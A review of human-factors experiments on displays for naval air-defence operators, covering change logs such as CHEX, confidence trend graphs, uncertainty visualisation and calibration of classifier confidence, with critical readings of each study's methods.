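A combat system can store every label and source behind a track, but the record helps operators only if they notice important changes in it. People often miss visible changes, a failure called change blindness, often because their attention was briefly elsewhere. A sudden change usually draws attention because part of the scene flashes or jumps. Someone who looks away misses that signal and has to compare the screen with a memory that usually lacks detail. A tactical map makes the comparison harder because the aircraft keep moving and many symbols look alike.

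In *Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events*, DiVita, Obermayer and colleagues (2004) found considerable change blindness on a combat display with only eight objects. On nearly a third of trials, participants needed two or more selections to find the object that had changed. On 15 percent of trials they made three wrong selections and then did no better than guessing.

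One remedy is a change log, a list beside the map that lets operators catch up on what they missed. The TADMUS prototype had a simple version in its list of past alerts, but nobody tested that part separately. In experiments, a later log helped people whose only job was to notice changes, but not people who also had to defend a ship.

### CHEX, a table linked to the map

Harvey Smallman and Mark St. John, of the San Diego company Pacific Science & Engineering, developed a log called CHEX (Change History EXplicit). Software detects changes and adds each one to a table, with the time, the aircraft's number and a short description. Selecting a row circles the aircraft on the map and highlights its other changes in the table. Selecting an aircraft on the map highlights its rows. Users can sort the table by time, aircraft or type of change.

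*Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool* summarises Smallman and St. John's first experiment, from 2003. Undergraduates watched a simplified air-defence map with 13 or 40 aircraft and had to identify the most threatening changes as fast as they could, both while watching the map and after a minute of mental arithmetic. The researchers compared four displays: a plain map, a map with an unlinked table, a map with the same table and red circles around changed aircraft, and CHEX, the paper's change awareness tool.

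With the plain map, participants correctly identified only 34 percent of the critical changes. They had expected to do better, and their confidence ratings fell by 26 percent after they tried the task. The unlinked table improved performance, but the red circles did not improve it further. The researchers had predicted that the circles would clutter the map and convey little because they all look the same.

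On the crowded map, CHEX users identified changes 80 percent faster than users of the plain map and 40 percent faster than users of the circles. St. John and Smallman (2006), in *Getting Back Up to Speed*, instead write that users of the circles took 29 percent more time than CHEX users. Both figures may describe the same result, because working 40 percent faster means taking about 29 percent less time.

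### Instant replay and unexplained markers

The next experiment tested replaying whatever the operator missed. In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, St. John, Smallman and Manes divided 35 people among five displays. Participants watched about 50 aircraft in three 15-minute scenarios, which averaged 36 significant changes each, such as a sudden descent or a turn toward the ship. They had to select each aircraft that changed and say what had changed. Five times per scenario, the screen went blank for 30 seconds or two minutes while the aircraft kept moving.

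| Display | What it added to the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | Nothing | Participants reported about 60% of changes |
| Replay | A button that replayed events since the last interruption at 20 times normal speed | About 60%, with the slowest responses |
| Replay with markers | Red triangles on changed aircraft and a "pop" sound, during the replay only | Almost 80% |
| Markers | The same triangles and sound when a change happened, with the triangle staying until the participant reported it | Few misses, but the most wrong answers |
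| CHEX | A new row in the table and a "pop" sound for each change | 100%, with the fastest responses and fewest wrong answers |

Participants reported changes more slowly with replay than with no aid. Without an aid, they took an average of 17 seconds to report a change that happened while they were watching and 23 seconds to report one that happened during an interruption. The averages were 22 and 32 seconds with replay, and 1 and 10 seconds with CHEX. Replaying a two-minute interruption takes six seconds, and the viewer still has to spot the change at 20 times normal speed.

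Participants nevertheless used the replay button more than 30 times per scenario, and they did not use it less as they gained experience. An aid's popularity is therefore weak evidence that it works, which is a reason to discount the high ratings officers gave the TADMUS evidence panel.

The triangle markers showed that an aircraft had changed but not how, so participants often guessed and made more wrong reports than people with no aid. A mark that read only "label changed" could cause the same problem on a real display, because the operator would have to guess the previous label.

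The perfect score for CHEX is less impressive than it looks. The log listed exactly the changes that participants had to report, so they could succeed by working through the rows. Real software would miss some important changes and list some trivial ones. Only about seven people tested each display, and some of them were recruited from the researchers' own company. Above all, the participants had no other tasks, such as deciding whether an aircraft was hostile or firing at it.

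### The same log with a ship to defend

Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues (2016), in *Supporting dynamic change detection*, put a copy of CHEX into a fuller simulation of the work of a tactical coordinator on a Canadian frigate. In their first experiment, 51 students each played 16 four-minute scenarios, 25 of them with the log and 26 without. They had four jobs at once:

- rate every aircraft as non-hostile, uncertain or hostile, using five cues such as altitude, origin and IFF;
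- judge how soon each hostile aircraft would reach the ship;
- shoot down the hostile aircraft, one missile at a time;
- notice when an aircraft became hostile.

The colour of each symbol showed the participant's own rating. If an aircraft rated non-hostile became hostile, its symbol stayed green until the participant checked the cues again and changed the rating. The only sign on the map was a change in the aircraft's speed or direction. Each scenario had 33 changes, including eight critical ones in which an aircraft became hostile.

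The log did not reduce the number of missed changes. Participants with the log missed 14.9 percent of the critical changes, and those without it missed 13.2 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The statement in the paper's opening summary that the log "actually worsens detection performance" overstates this result.

Hostile aircraft hit the ship significantly more often when participants had the log. Participants also rated their mental load higher with the log, at 7.2 out of 10 compared with 6.3 without it. The hits are the strongest evidence against the log, because the purpose of the task was to prevent them.

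The researchers also tracked participants' eyes, which let them separate changes that people never looked at from changes that they looked at but did not act on. The log made no significant difference to how often people failed to look at a change, but it increased how often they looked at one without acting on it. Vallières and colleagues report that participants with the log had looked at the changes they missed for an average of 1.1 seconds, compared with 0.7 seconds for participants without it.

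However, this measure counted looks at the aircraft's row in the table as well as at the aircraft itself. Almost half of the 1.1 seconds went to the table, and participants with the log looked at the aircraft itself for slightly less time than the others. The measure also counted any gaze within 50 pixels of a row, on a screen 768 pixels high, so someone reading one row could apparently be counted as looking at its neighbours. Part of the increase may therefore come from how the researchers defined a look.

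### Why the log may have hurt

Vallières and colleagues attribute the result to limited attention. Four simultaneous tasks already took up most of the participants' attention. The log gave them more to read, and they also had to decide whether to check it now or keep watching the radar. People under a heavy load may also take in a smaller area around the point they are looking at, so they can look at a change without noticing it.

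Participants looked at the log only 2.4 percent of the time, or about six seconds per four-minute scenario. Surprisingly, so little use led to more hits on the ship. The researchers think merely having the table on the screen may change how people work. The radar picture was also slightly smaller to make room for the table, which could explain the result, but they consider this effect negligible because the symbols stayed the same size. A third group with an empty panel in place of the table could have tested both ideas.

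In the second experiment, 39 other students used the same simulation, but the computer rated each aircraft's threat and the students only had to press a button when they noticed that one had become hostile. This time the log substantially reduced the number of missed changes, made the students faster, and lowered their workload.

| Measure | Four jobs, no log | Four jobs, with log | One job, no log | One job, with log |
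|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental load, out of 10 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| Time pressure, out of 10 | 6.4 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 5.1 |
| Time spent looking at the log | – | 2.4% | – | 11.5% |
| Aircraft selections made through the log | – | 12.5% | – | 45.5% |

The researchers conclude that whether CHEX helps depends on the other work its user has to do. This is probably right, but the two experiments also differed in other ways. In the second, the computer supplied the threat rating, and each row turned grey once the participant had reported that change, so the log also served as a list of unfinished work.

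The researchers also measured misses differently in the first experiment, where they counted a change as noticed if the participant took any action on the aircraft within 15 seconds. A click during a routine check would have counted even if the participant hadn't noticed the change. Vallières and colleagues acknowledge that this may have hidden some misses, so the log's true effect on misses in that experiment could have been better or worse than the figures suggest.

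The 2005 log listed only significant changes and made a sound for each. The 2016 version silently listed every change, with a separate line for each cue that had changed, and about three quarters of the changes it recorded were not critical. The second experiment shows that even this unfiltered log can help someone with time to read it. But none of these experiments tested the filtered version, with its sound, on people who also had to defend a ship. A navy would be more likely to want that version, and the 2016 result does not rule it out.

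All the participants were students who had about 24 minutes of practice. Trained operators might have more attention to spare because they would do the routine work faster, but they would also have radio circuits to listen to and, as on the Vincennes, a captain asking questions.

### Coming back after an interruption

A change log should be most useful after an interruption, when the operator has missed everything that happened on the screen. Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues tested this in the same frigate simulation (*Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment*, 2015). They divided 62 students among three displays: one with no aid, one with a change log modelled on CHEX, and one with a timeline showing when each aircraft would reach the ship. In half the scenarios, the screen went blank for 24 seconds while participants answered three questions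 about the mission.

Both aids slowed participants' return to work after an interruption. Participants took 2.1 seconds to make their first move without an aid, 2.6 seconds with the log and 3.0 seconds with the timeline. A delay of half a second is small, but other results also suggested that the aids hindered participants. Participants without an aid were making decisions at their usual speed again 20 to 40 seconds after the interruption, while those with either aid still seemed slower, although this result was just short of statistical significance. Participants with the log also reported more mental load and time pressure. They tended to destroy hostile aircraft later than participants with no aid, but this difference was not significant either.

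Hodgetts and colleagues suggest that the aids narrowed people's attention. In the first three seconds after the interruption, participants without an aid moved their eyes between different parts of the screen more often than those with one. They spent over a second looking at the outer part of the radar, while those with the log spent almost no time there and looked mostly at the centre. A difference this large may be partly due to the new screen layout, since the log took up space on the right.

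The main weakness of the experiment is that no aircraft became hostile during the interruption or in the 20 seconds before and after it. The researchers designed it this way to separate the effect of broken concentration from the effect of missing a threat. But this left the log with no urgent changes to show, so the experiment measured the log's drawbacks after an interruption without measuring the benefit that would justify them.

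This affects a disagreement about whether to show such aids just after an interruption. Hodgetts and colleagues suggest removing them then, because the workload is highest, and bringing them back gradually. St. John and Smallman suggest that the return from an interruption may be the only time when it is worth putting changes directly on the map despite the clutter. They base this partly on a different task, supervising a mission, in which users did better when new messages appeared on the map at once and older ones stayed hidden.

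Hiding the log makes sense if nothing important has happened, but the operator can't know that without checking. A compromise would be to show only the changes that may require action and keep the rest of the log closed until the operator has reviewed them.

### Which label changes belong in the log

None of these experiments included a classifier whose labels flicker. The closest equivalent was the computer's threat rating in the second 2016 experiment, and that rating changed only when the aircraft's status had actually changed.

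Flickering labels would quickly fill a log. If a classifier is right in 70 percent of frames and its errors are independent, its label differs from the previous one in 42 percent of frames (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). At four frames a second, that is roughly 100 changes a minute for one track and 1,000 for ten. The log that students barely read in 2016 recorded about eight changes a minute. Errors that persist from frame to frame would make the label change less often, but even with a tenth as many changes, ten tracks would produce about 12 times as many a minute as the 2016 log recorded.

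The stored record can keep every frame's label for investigators. The log on the screen should start from the steadier track-level label and then include only changes that could affect what the operator does. St. John and Smallman call such simple filters "trip wires". In related work they describe, software used fairly simple rules to rate aircraft by threat and faded the symbols of the less threatening ones, which improved performance substantially. For machine labels, useful entries might be:

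- **A new type that matters:** "bird" becomes "drone", or "aircraft" becomes "missile". A change from "drone" to a particular model of drone usually only adds detail.
- **A label that won't settle:** one row, such as "drone or bird, unsettled since 10:04", which the software updates instead of adding a new row for each change.
- **A possible switch of object:** two tracks have crossed, or a track has jumped in speed or position, so the old label may belong to something else.
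- **A lost source:** the camera or receiver that the label depends on has stopped reporting. If the whole ship's IFF fails, one row for the ship is better than a row for each track.
- **A new rule:** a higher alert state has turned several "unknown" tracks into "hostile" ones without any new sensor data. This also needs only one row.

Each row about a label change should give the old label, the new one, the time and the source, so that the operator doesn't have to guess as participants did with the red triangles. A slow drift in confidence is easier to see on a graph than in a list.

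Filters can delay important entries. If the software waits until a new label has lasted five seconds, an object moving at 40 metres a second travels 200 metres before the entry appears. Designers could log changes to a dangerous type immediately and delay only changes to a harmless one. This would produce more false entries, but a row such as "aircraft became missile, 2 seconds ago" would show how new the missile label was.

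A filter can also hide evidence that a track has been misidentified. In the 2005 experiment, the researchers told participants to ignore changes by friendly aircraft and by aircraft flying along air lanes. That was sensible in a simulation where those identities were correct, but on a real ship the same rule would hide new evidence about a hostile aircraft wrongly marked as friendly. Changes that contradict a track's current identification should therefore pass the filter, whatever that identification is. Vallières and colleagues add that a system that ranks changes by importance will make some errors, and that operators may come to distrust it or rely on it too much.

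The remaining design choice is where to show a change. A table at the side keeps the map clear, but the busy participants in 2016 rarely looked at it. Vallières and colleagues recommend testing notices within the radar picture. Smallman and St. John's circles and triangles show the danger of this approach, but those marks did not explain what had changed. A text tag beside the symbol, such as "Was bird", could explain the change and would fit easily into one of the twelve-character lines that the Navy's symbol guide already provides. The software could remove the tag after a minute, or as soon as the operator selected the track.

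## Showing confidence over time and by source: experiments with pilots and operators

A change log suits events that happen at one moment, such as a new label. But a machine's confidence can fall from 95 to 60 percent over half a minute while the label stays the same. A confidence trend display plots confidence over time as a line ending at the current value. Designers can also show how good the inputs are, for example how accurate each sensor reading is or whether two sources disagree. Researchers have tested both kinds of display with people making decisions.

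### Pilots with an icing aid

The best evidence for a trend display comes from aviation. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a neural-network aid that helps pilots detect and handle ice in flight. Pilots need to know where the ice is because wing ice and tail ice can cause different kinds of stall, and the recovery from one can make the other worse.

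Thirty instructor pilots, in two groups of 15, each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other saw continually updated information about the aid's confidence, including how it had changed. An overall reliability figure doesn't show how accuracy varies with conditions. For example, an aid that is right 80 percent of the time might be right 95 percent of the time in familiar conditions and only half the time in unfamiliar ones.

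Pilots who saw the updated confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

An earlier icing experiment, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, shows why reversals matter. It compared nine pilots without an aid, nine with a display of the aircraft's icing status and nine with a display that told them what to do. Each pilot flew 20 approaches. Both displays helped when they were accurate, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, particularly with the display that gave commands.

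A pilot who drops bad advice early avoids some of its harmful effects. The reversals in the 2006 experiment therefore suggest that the updated display helped pilots recover from wrong advice, although pilots may also have avoided some stalls by accepting correct advice sooner.

The 2006 experiment provides limited evidence about showing confidence history on a screen. The updated group saw both the current confidence and its trend, so the current number alone might have produced the whole benefit. A third group that saw the number without the trend line would have separated their effects. The pilots also got feedback from the aircraft, which kept flying badly if they had chosen the wrong response, whereas an operator who marks an airliner as a fighter gets no comparable feedback before the missile hits.

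### Air-defence operators who saw the uncertainty

*Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario* (2014) comes closer to the cases at sea. Twenty-two experienced air traffic operators had a few minutes to identify objects in an air-defence scenario and rank them by priority. All of them used a prototype that plotted sensor data over time. For one of the two groups, it also showed how uncertain the data were:

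- the thickness of a line showed how accurate a sensor value was;
- a semi-transparent circle showed where the object might be;
- a number between 0 and 1 gave the quality of the track.

Operators who saw the uncertainty needed significantly fewer attempts to reach a final identification. They also chose higher priorities and labelled more objects hostile or suspect. The extra information did not make them slower or increase the workload they reported, but it had no significant effect on correct identifications, misses, false alarms or the operators' confidence in their decisions.

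The researchers suggest that experts who see uncertainty assume the worst when safety is at stake. Assuming the worst would make sense in a fight with missiles in the air, but it could be disastrous near an airline route. The display showed that a measurement was poor but not which mistake would be worse, so the operators had to judge that themselves.

With about 11 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on accuracy. The display also showed uncertainty about measurements, not identity. A wide circle, for example, means an object could be anywhere within a kilometre, but doesn't make it any more likely to be a fighter rather than an airliner. An operator who treats poor position data as a sign of danger is counting missing information as evidence, much as the Patriot crew could have done with the Tornado's silence.

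### Fighter pilots and past sensor values

Fighter pilots have classified objects using three versions of a display. The first showed text about the object and gave no automated help. The second added the software's suggested class. The third also added a graph of the sensor values that the software had used, including their uncertain past values.

The pilots made the most correct classifications with the third version and trusted it most. They were slower with both versions that had automated help than with plain text, and their workload was slightly higher with the third. Their confidence in their own decisions did not differ between the versions.

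This is the most direct support for showing an operator the data behind a label. But the third version added the current sensor values, their history and their uncertainty all at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to the history alone. The several extra seconds would also matter less to a pilot who is still far from an unknown aircraft than to the Patriot crew in 2003, who had about a minute for the whole decision.

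A thesis on such displays, *Transparency for future semi-automated systems*, similarly concludes across several fields that showing how a system reasons and performs can improve decisions and help match trust to the system's reliability, but may also add work and slow decisions.

### What a higher number makes people do

Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, measured how people respond to an automated aid's stated confidence. Forty-one students looked for a hidden enemy target in simulated radar images, each shown for one second. The aid then displayed its confidence that a target was present, as a percentage and a coloured bar. The percentages were well calibrated, meaning they matched how often a target was really there. The students answered and immediately learned whether they were right.

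The table gives the results. A false alarm here means reporting a target in an image that had none.

| Aid's confidence | Images with a target | "Target" answers, good images | False alarms, good images | False alarms, poor images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 77% | 63% | 81% |
| 50% | 50% | 52% | 40% | 58% |
| 25% | 25% | 34% | 26% | 41% |
| No aid | 50% | – | 36% | 57% |

The students followed the aid's confidence closely, and raised more false alarms when it was higher. Spain and Bliss see this as a form of automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's cue instead of examining the image oneself. But even an ideal user would report more targets when targets were more common, and so would raise more false alarms per empty image.

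The students' accuracy is a better sign of trouble. With good images, the published averages imply that they were right about 70 percent of the time when the aid was 75 percent confident. They would have been right 75 percent of the time if they had ignored the image and always answered "target". The images did give them useful information, since they were right about 62 percent of the time when the aid's confidence was 50 percent, which gave them no help. They apparently matched how often they answered "target" to the aid's confidence instead of combining that number with what they had seen.

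Always answering "target" would be an absurd rule for firing missiles, because it treats a false alarm as no worse than a miss.

The aid's reputation also affected how students responded to its confidence levels. Spain and Bliss told some students that the aid was highly advanced and others that it was obsolete, although both versions showed the same confidence levels with the same share of targets. When images were poor and the aid was 75 percent confident, students with the "advanced" aid reported a target in about 20 of 24 images, compared with 18 for those with the "obsolete" one. A crew that has often heard its combat system praised may likewise treat a 75 percent classification as more certain than it is.

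### When advisers disagree

Experiments from 2026 test how people make decisions with modern AI advice, but none shows them a live confidence curve for a tracked object. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), human teams answered questions with help from two AI agents. When the agents agreed, teams were less likely to reject good advice, and those that switched to the shared answer were usually right. When the agents disagreed, teams became more cautious and made more mistakes.

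This doesn't show that hiding the disagreement would have helped. AI systems tend to disagree on harder questions, so accuracy would probably have dropped anyway. A fair test would give two sets of teams the same disputed questions and show the disagreement to only one set.

Fifteen pairs of pilots flew a simulated route with weather pictures from the aircraft's own radar and from NEXRAD, a network of ground radars. When the two pictures conflicted, the crews trusted their own radar more but still used NEXRAD. They reacted cautiously, often flying around weather they could have flown through. The cautious choice is obvious for an airliner but not for a warship, which may be hit if it holds fire and may kill a friendly crew if it fires. A display that makes a warship's officers "more cautious" could therefore push them toward either mistake.

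Advice can also conflict with a person's own first judgment. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy to identify a target, gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answer. Compared with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, the cadets had better-calibrated trust in the algorithm and were less prone to follow or reject its advice without good reason.

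Military education may explain part of this difference, as the researchers suggest. But the two groups may also have differed in their interest in the subject or familiarity with AI, because fewer than half of the cadets contacted completed the survey and the public respondents had taken part in an earlier one. The survey also did not reproduce the noise, time pressure or presence of superior officers in a combat information centre.

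Kahn and colleagues use the Vincennes as an example of people rejecting a correct machine. They write that Aegis identified Flight 655 as a civilian airliner and that the crew overruled it. The Navy's inquiry contradicts this. Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type, and a crew member supplied the label.

### When 90 percent does not mean nine in ten

A confidence curve can mislead if the scores are badly calibrated. To check calibration, testers group many tracks by the software's confidence and count how often the labels in each group were right. Suppose a classifier labels 400 tracks with 70 percent confidence and 600 with 90 percent confidence. It labels 280 of the first group correctly, which is 70 percent, but only 432 of the second, which is 72 percent.

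The usual summary, expected calibration error, averages the gaps, weighting each by its share of the tracks. Here that is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 18, or 10.8 percentage points. This average understates the practical effect on a trend display. If these rates also apply to a single track as its score changes, an operator who watches the line climb from 70 to 90 percent sees what looks like strong confirmation, although the chance that the label is right has risen by only two points.

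People may learn to correct a biased score. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this in *Learning to Trust* with 200 people who judged whether an AI had correctly picked the more common colour in a cloud of moving dots. The two colours were equally common, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue. Each participant judged 50 answers and learned after each one whether their judgment was right. The researchers varied how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

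| AI's confidence | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Correct judgments, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

The participants corrected a large bias. In the "too high" condition, the published settings imply that an answer displayed with 70 percent confidence was right only about a quarter of the time, yet by the end participants did as well as those with the standard scores. Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a simple model:

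log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence

Here b is the person's basic trust in the AI, and w is how strongly the person responds to its confidence. After each answer, both values change in proportion to how wrong the person's expectation was. Participants trusted the AI too much at first, expecting it to be right about 65 percent of the time when it stated 50 percent confidence.

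The reversed condition, in which the AI was more often right when it stated low confidence, was much harder. Forty-four percent of the participants in this condition failed to reach 60 percent accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15 percent in the other conditions. Many of them ended up ignoring the confidence instead of treating low confidence as a sign that the AI was right. A classifier might behave this way on part of its task, for example if a new drone looks so much like a gull that the clearest pictures produce the most confident wrong labels.

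These results are less useful to a navy than they appear. Participants learned the correct answer within seconds, 50 times in about nine minutes, and the task made it unusually easy to tell right answers from wrong ones. Air-defence crews often never learn what an object was, and they can't risk making ten poor decisions while they get used to the software. Replaying recorded tracks with known answers could provide this feedback in training if the recordings resemble conditions where the ship will operate.

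The other reply is to correct the score before it reaches the screen. If tests show that classifications scored at 90 percent are right only 72 percent of the time, the software can display 72. But the right correction depends on the mix of friends and enemies. For example, a rifle-mounted version of IFF might report "unknown" if no answer comes. Suppose one friendly transponder in ten fails and enemies never answer. In a training exercise with equal numbers of friends and enemies, an "unknown" person is an enemy 91 percent of the time. With the same equipment on a patrol where 95 people in 100 are friends, the figure is 34 percent.

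Calibration alone doesn't make a display useful. If half of all objects are drones, software that reports "50 percent drone" for every object is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the operator distinguish drones from other objects. Users may also ignore a helpful number. In a comparison of several formats for showing an aid's confidence, none changed people's trust or performance compared with a display that left it out. In tests with an automatic image classifier, trust depended mainly on the classifier's accuracy and did not rise when people saw its confidence. One proposed explanation is that the classifier's raw probability for its chosen label was a poor measure of confidence.

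### A rising line built on the same evidence

Repeated frames can inflate later scores even when the starting score is calibrated. In the ten-frame example, twenty more frames with the same share of "drone" labels would raise the stated probability from 97 percent to above 99.99 percent, which looks like proof. With the correction for repeated errors, it would rise only from 80 to 85 percent. Testers therefore need to check calibration at several track lengths, because a score can be accurate after one second and badly inflated after ten.

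None of these experiments showed people a confidence line that rose on repeated evidence, so only indirect findings support the claim that such a line would persuade them. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), people's confidence in their own answers moved toward the AI's confidence, and part of the shift remained when they later worked alone. Their own accuracy made no difference to this. If the same happens at a console, an inflated line could leave an operator too certain even after it is no longer displayed. Immediate feedback weakened the effect, but operators in combat usually lack feedback.

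*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates confidence from accuracy more directly. Participants answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after seeing an explanation of it. Seeing the AI's answer substantially improved their accuracy, to 49.8 percent. Accuracy was 48.8 percent after the explanation, yet participants grew more confident over the course of the experiment. The rise in confidence was small, and the reported statistics imply only about 27 participants. The study also tested explanations rather than a rising confidence line, though both can make an answer more convincing without making it more likely to be right.

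The strongest opposing evidence still comes from the pilots who reversed their first response more often. A display that only reinforced the aid's current answer should have made them hold on to it. But confidence is easier to use well when it falls because conditions get worse than when it rises because a camera keeps taking the same picture.

Designers can reduce the risk by discounting repeated frames, so that the line flattens when no new information arrives. They can also draw a separate line for each source. With the drone near the ship, a single combined line would jump from 49 to 85 percent when the signals receiver reported the control link. Separate lines would show that the camera and radar estimates had not changed and that the whole increase came from the receiver's report.

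More lines take longer to read, and extra detail can make decisions worse. A review by DST Group, part of Australia's defence department, describes a task in which people identified targets less well when a symbol for uncertainty also carried a written confidence level. It also found that animated displays of uncertainty were generally less effective than static ones. That favours a still graph of the last minute over a symbol that pulses or fades as confidence changes, since an operator can take in the graph at a glance.

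The software could also draw attention to the graph only when it matters. In an experiment where users received cues when they trusted an automated system too much or too little, every type of cue matched their trust to the system's reliability better than no cue. For a tracked object, a cue would be most useful after the operator has made a decision. If someone marks a track hostile when confidence in the missile label is 90 percent, and confidence then drops to 60 percent, the display could automatically show the graph beside the track.
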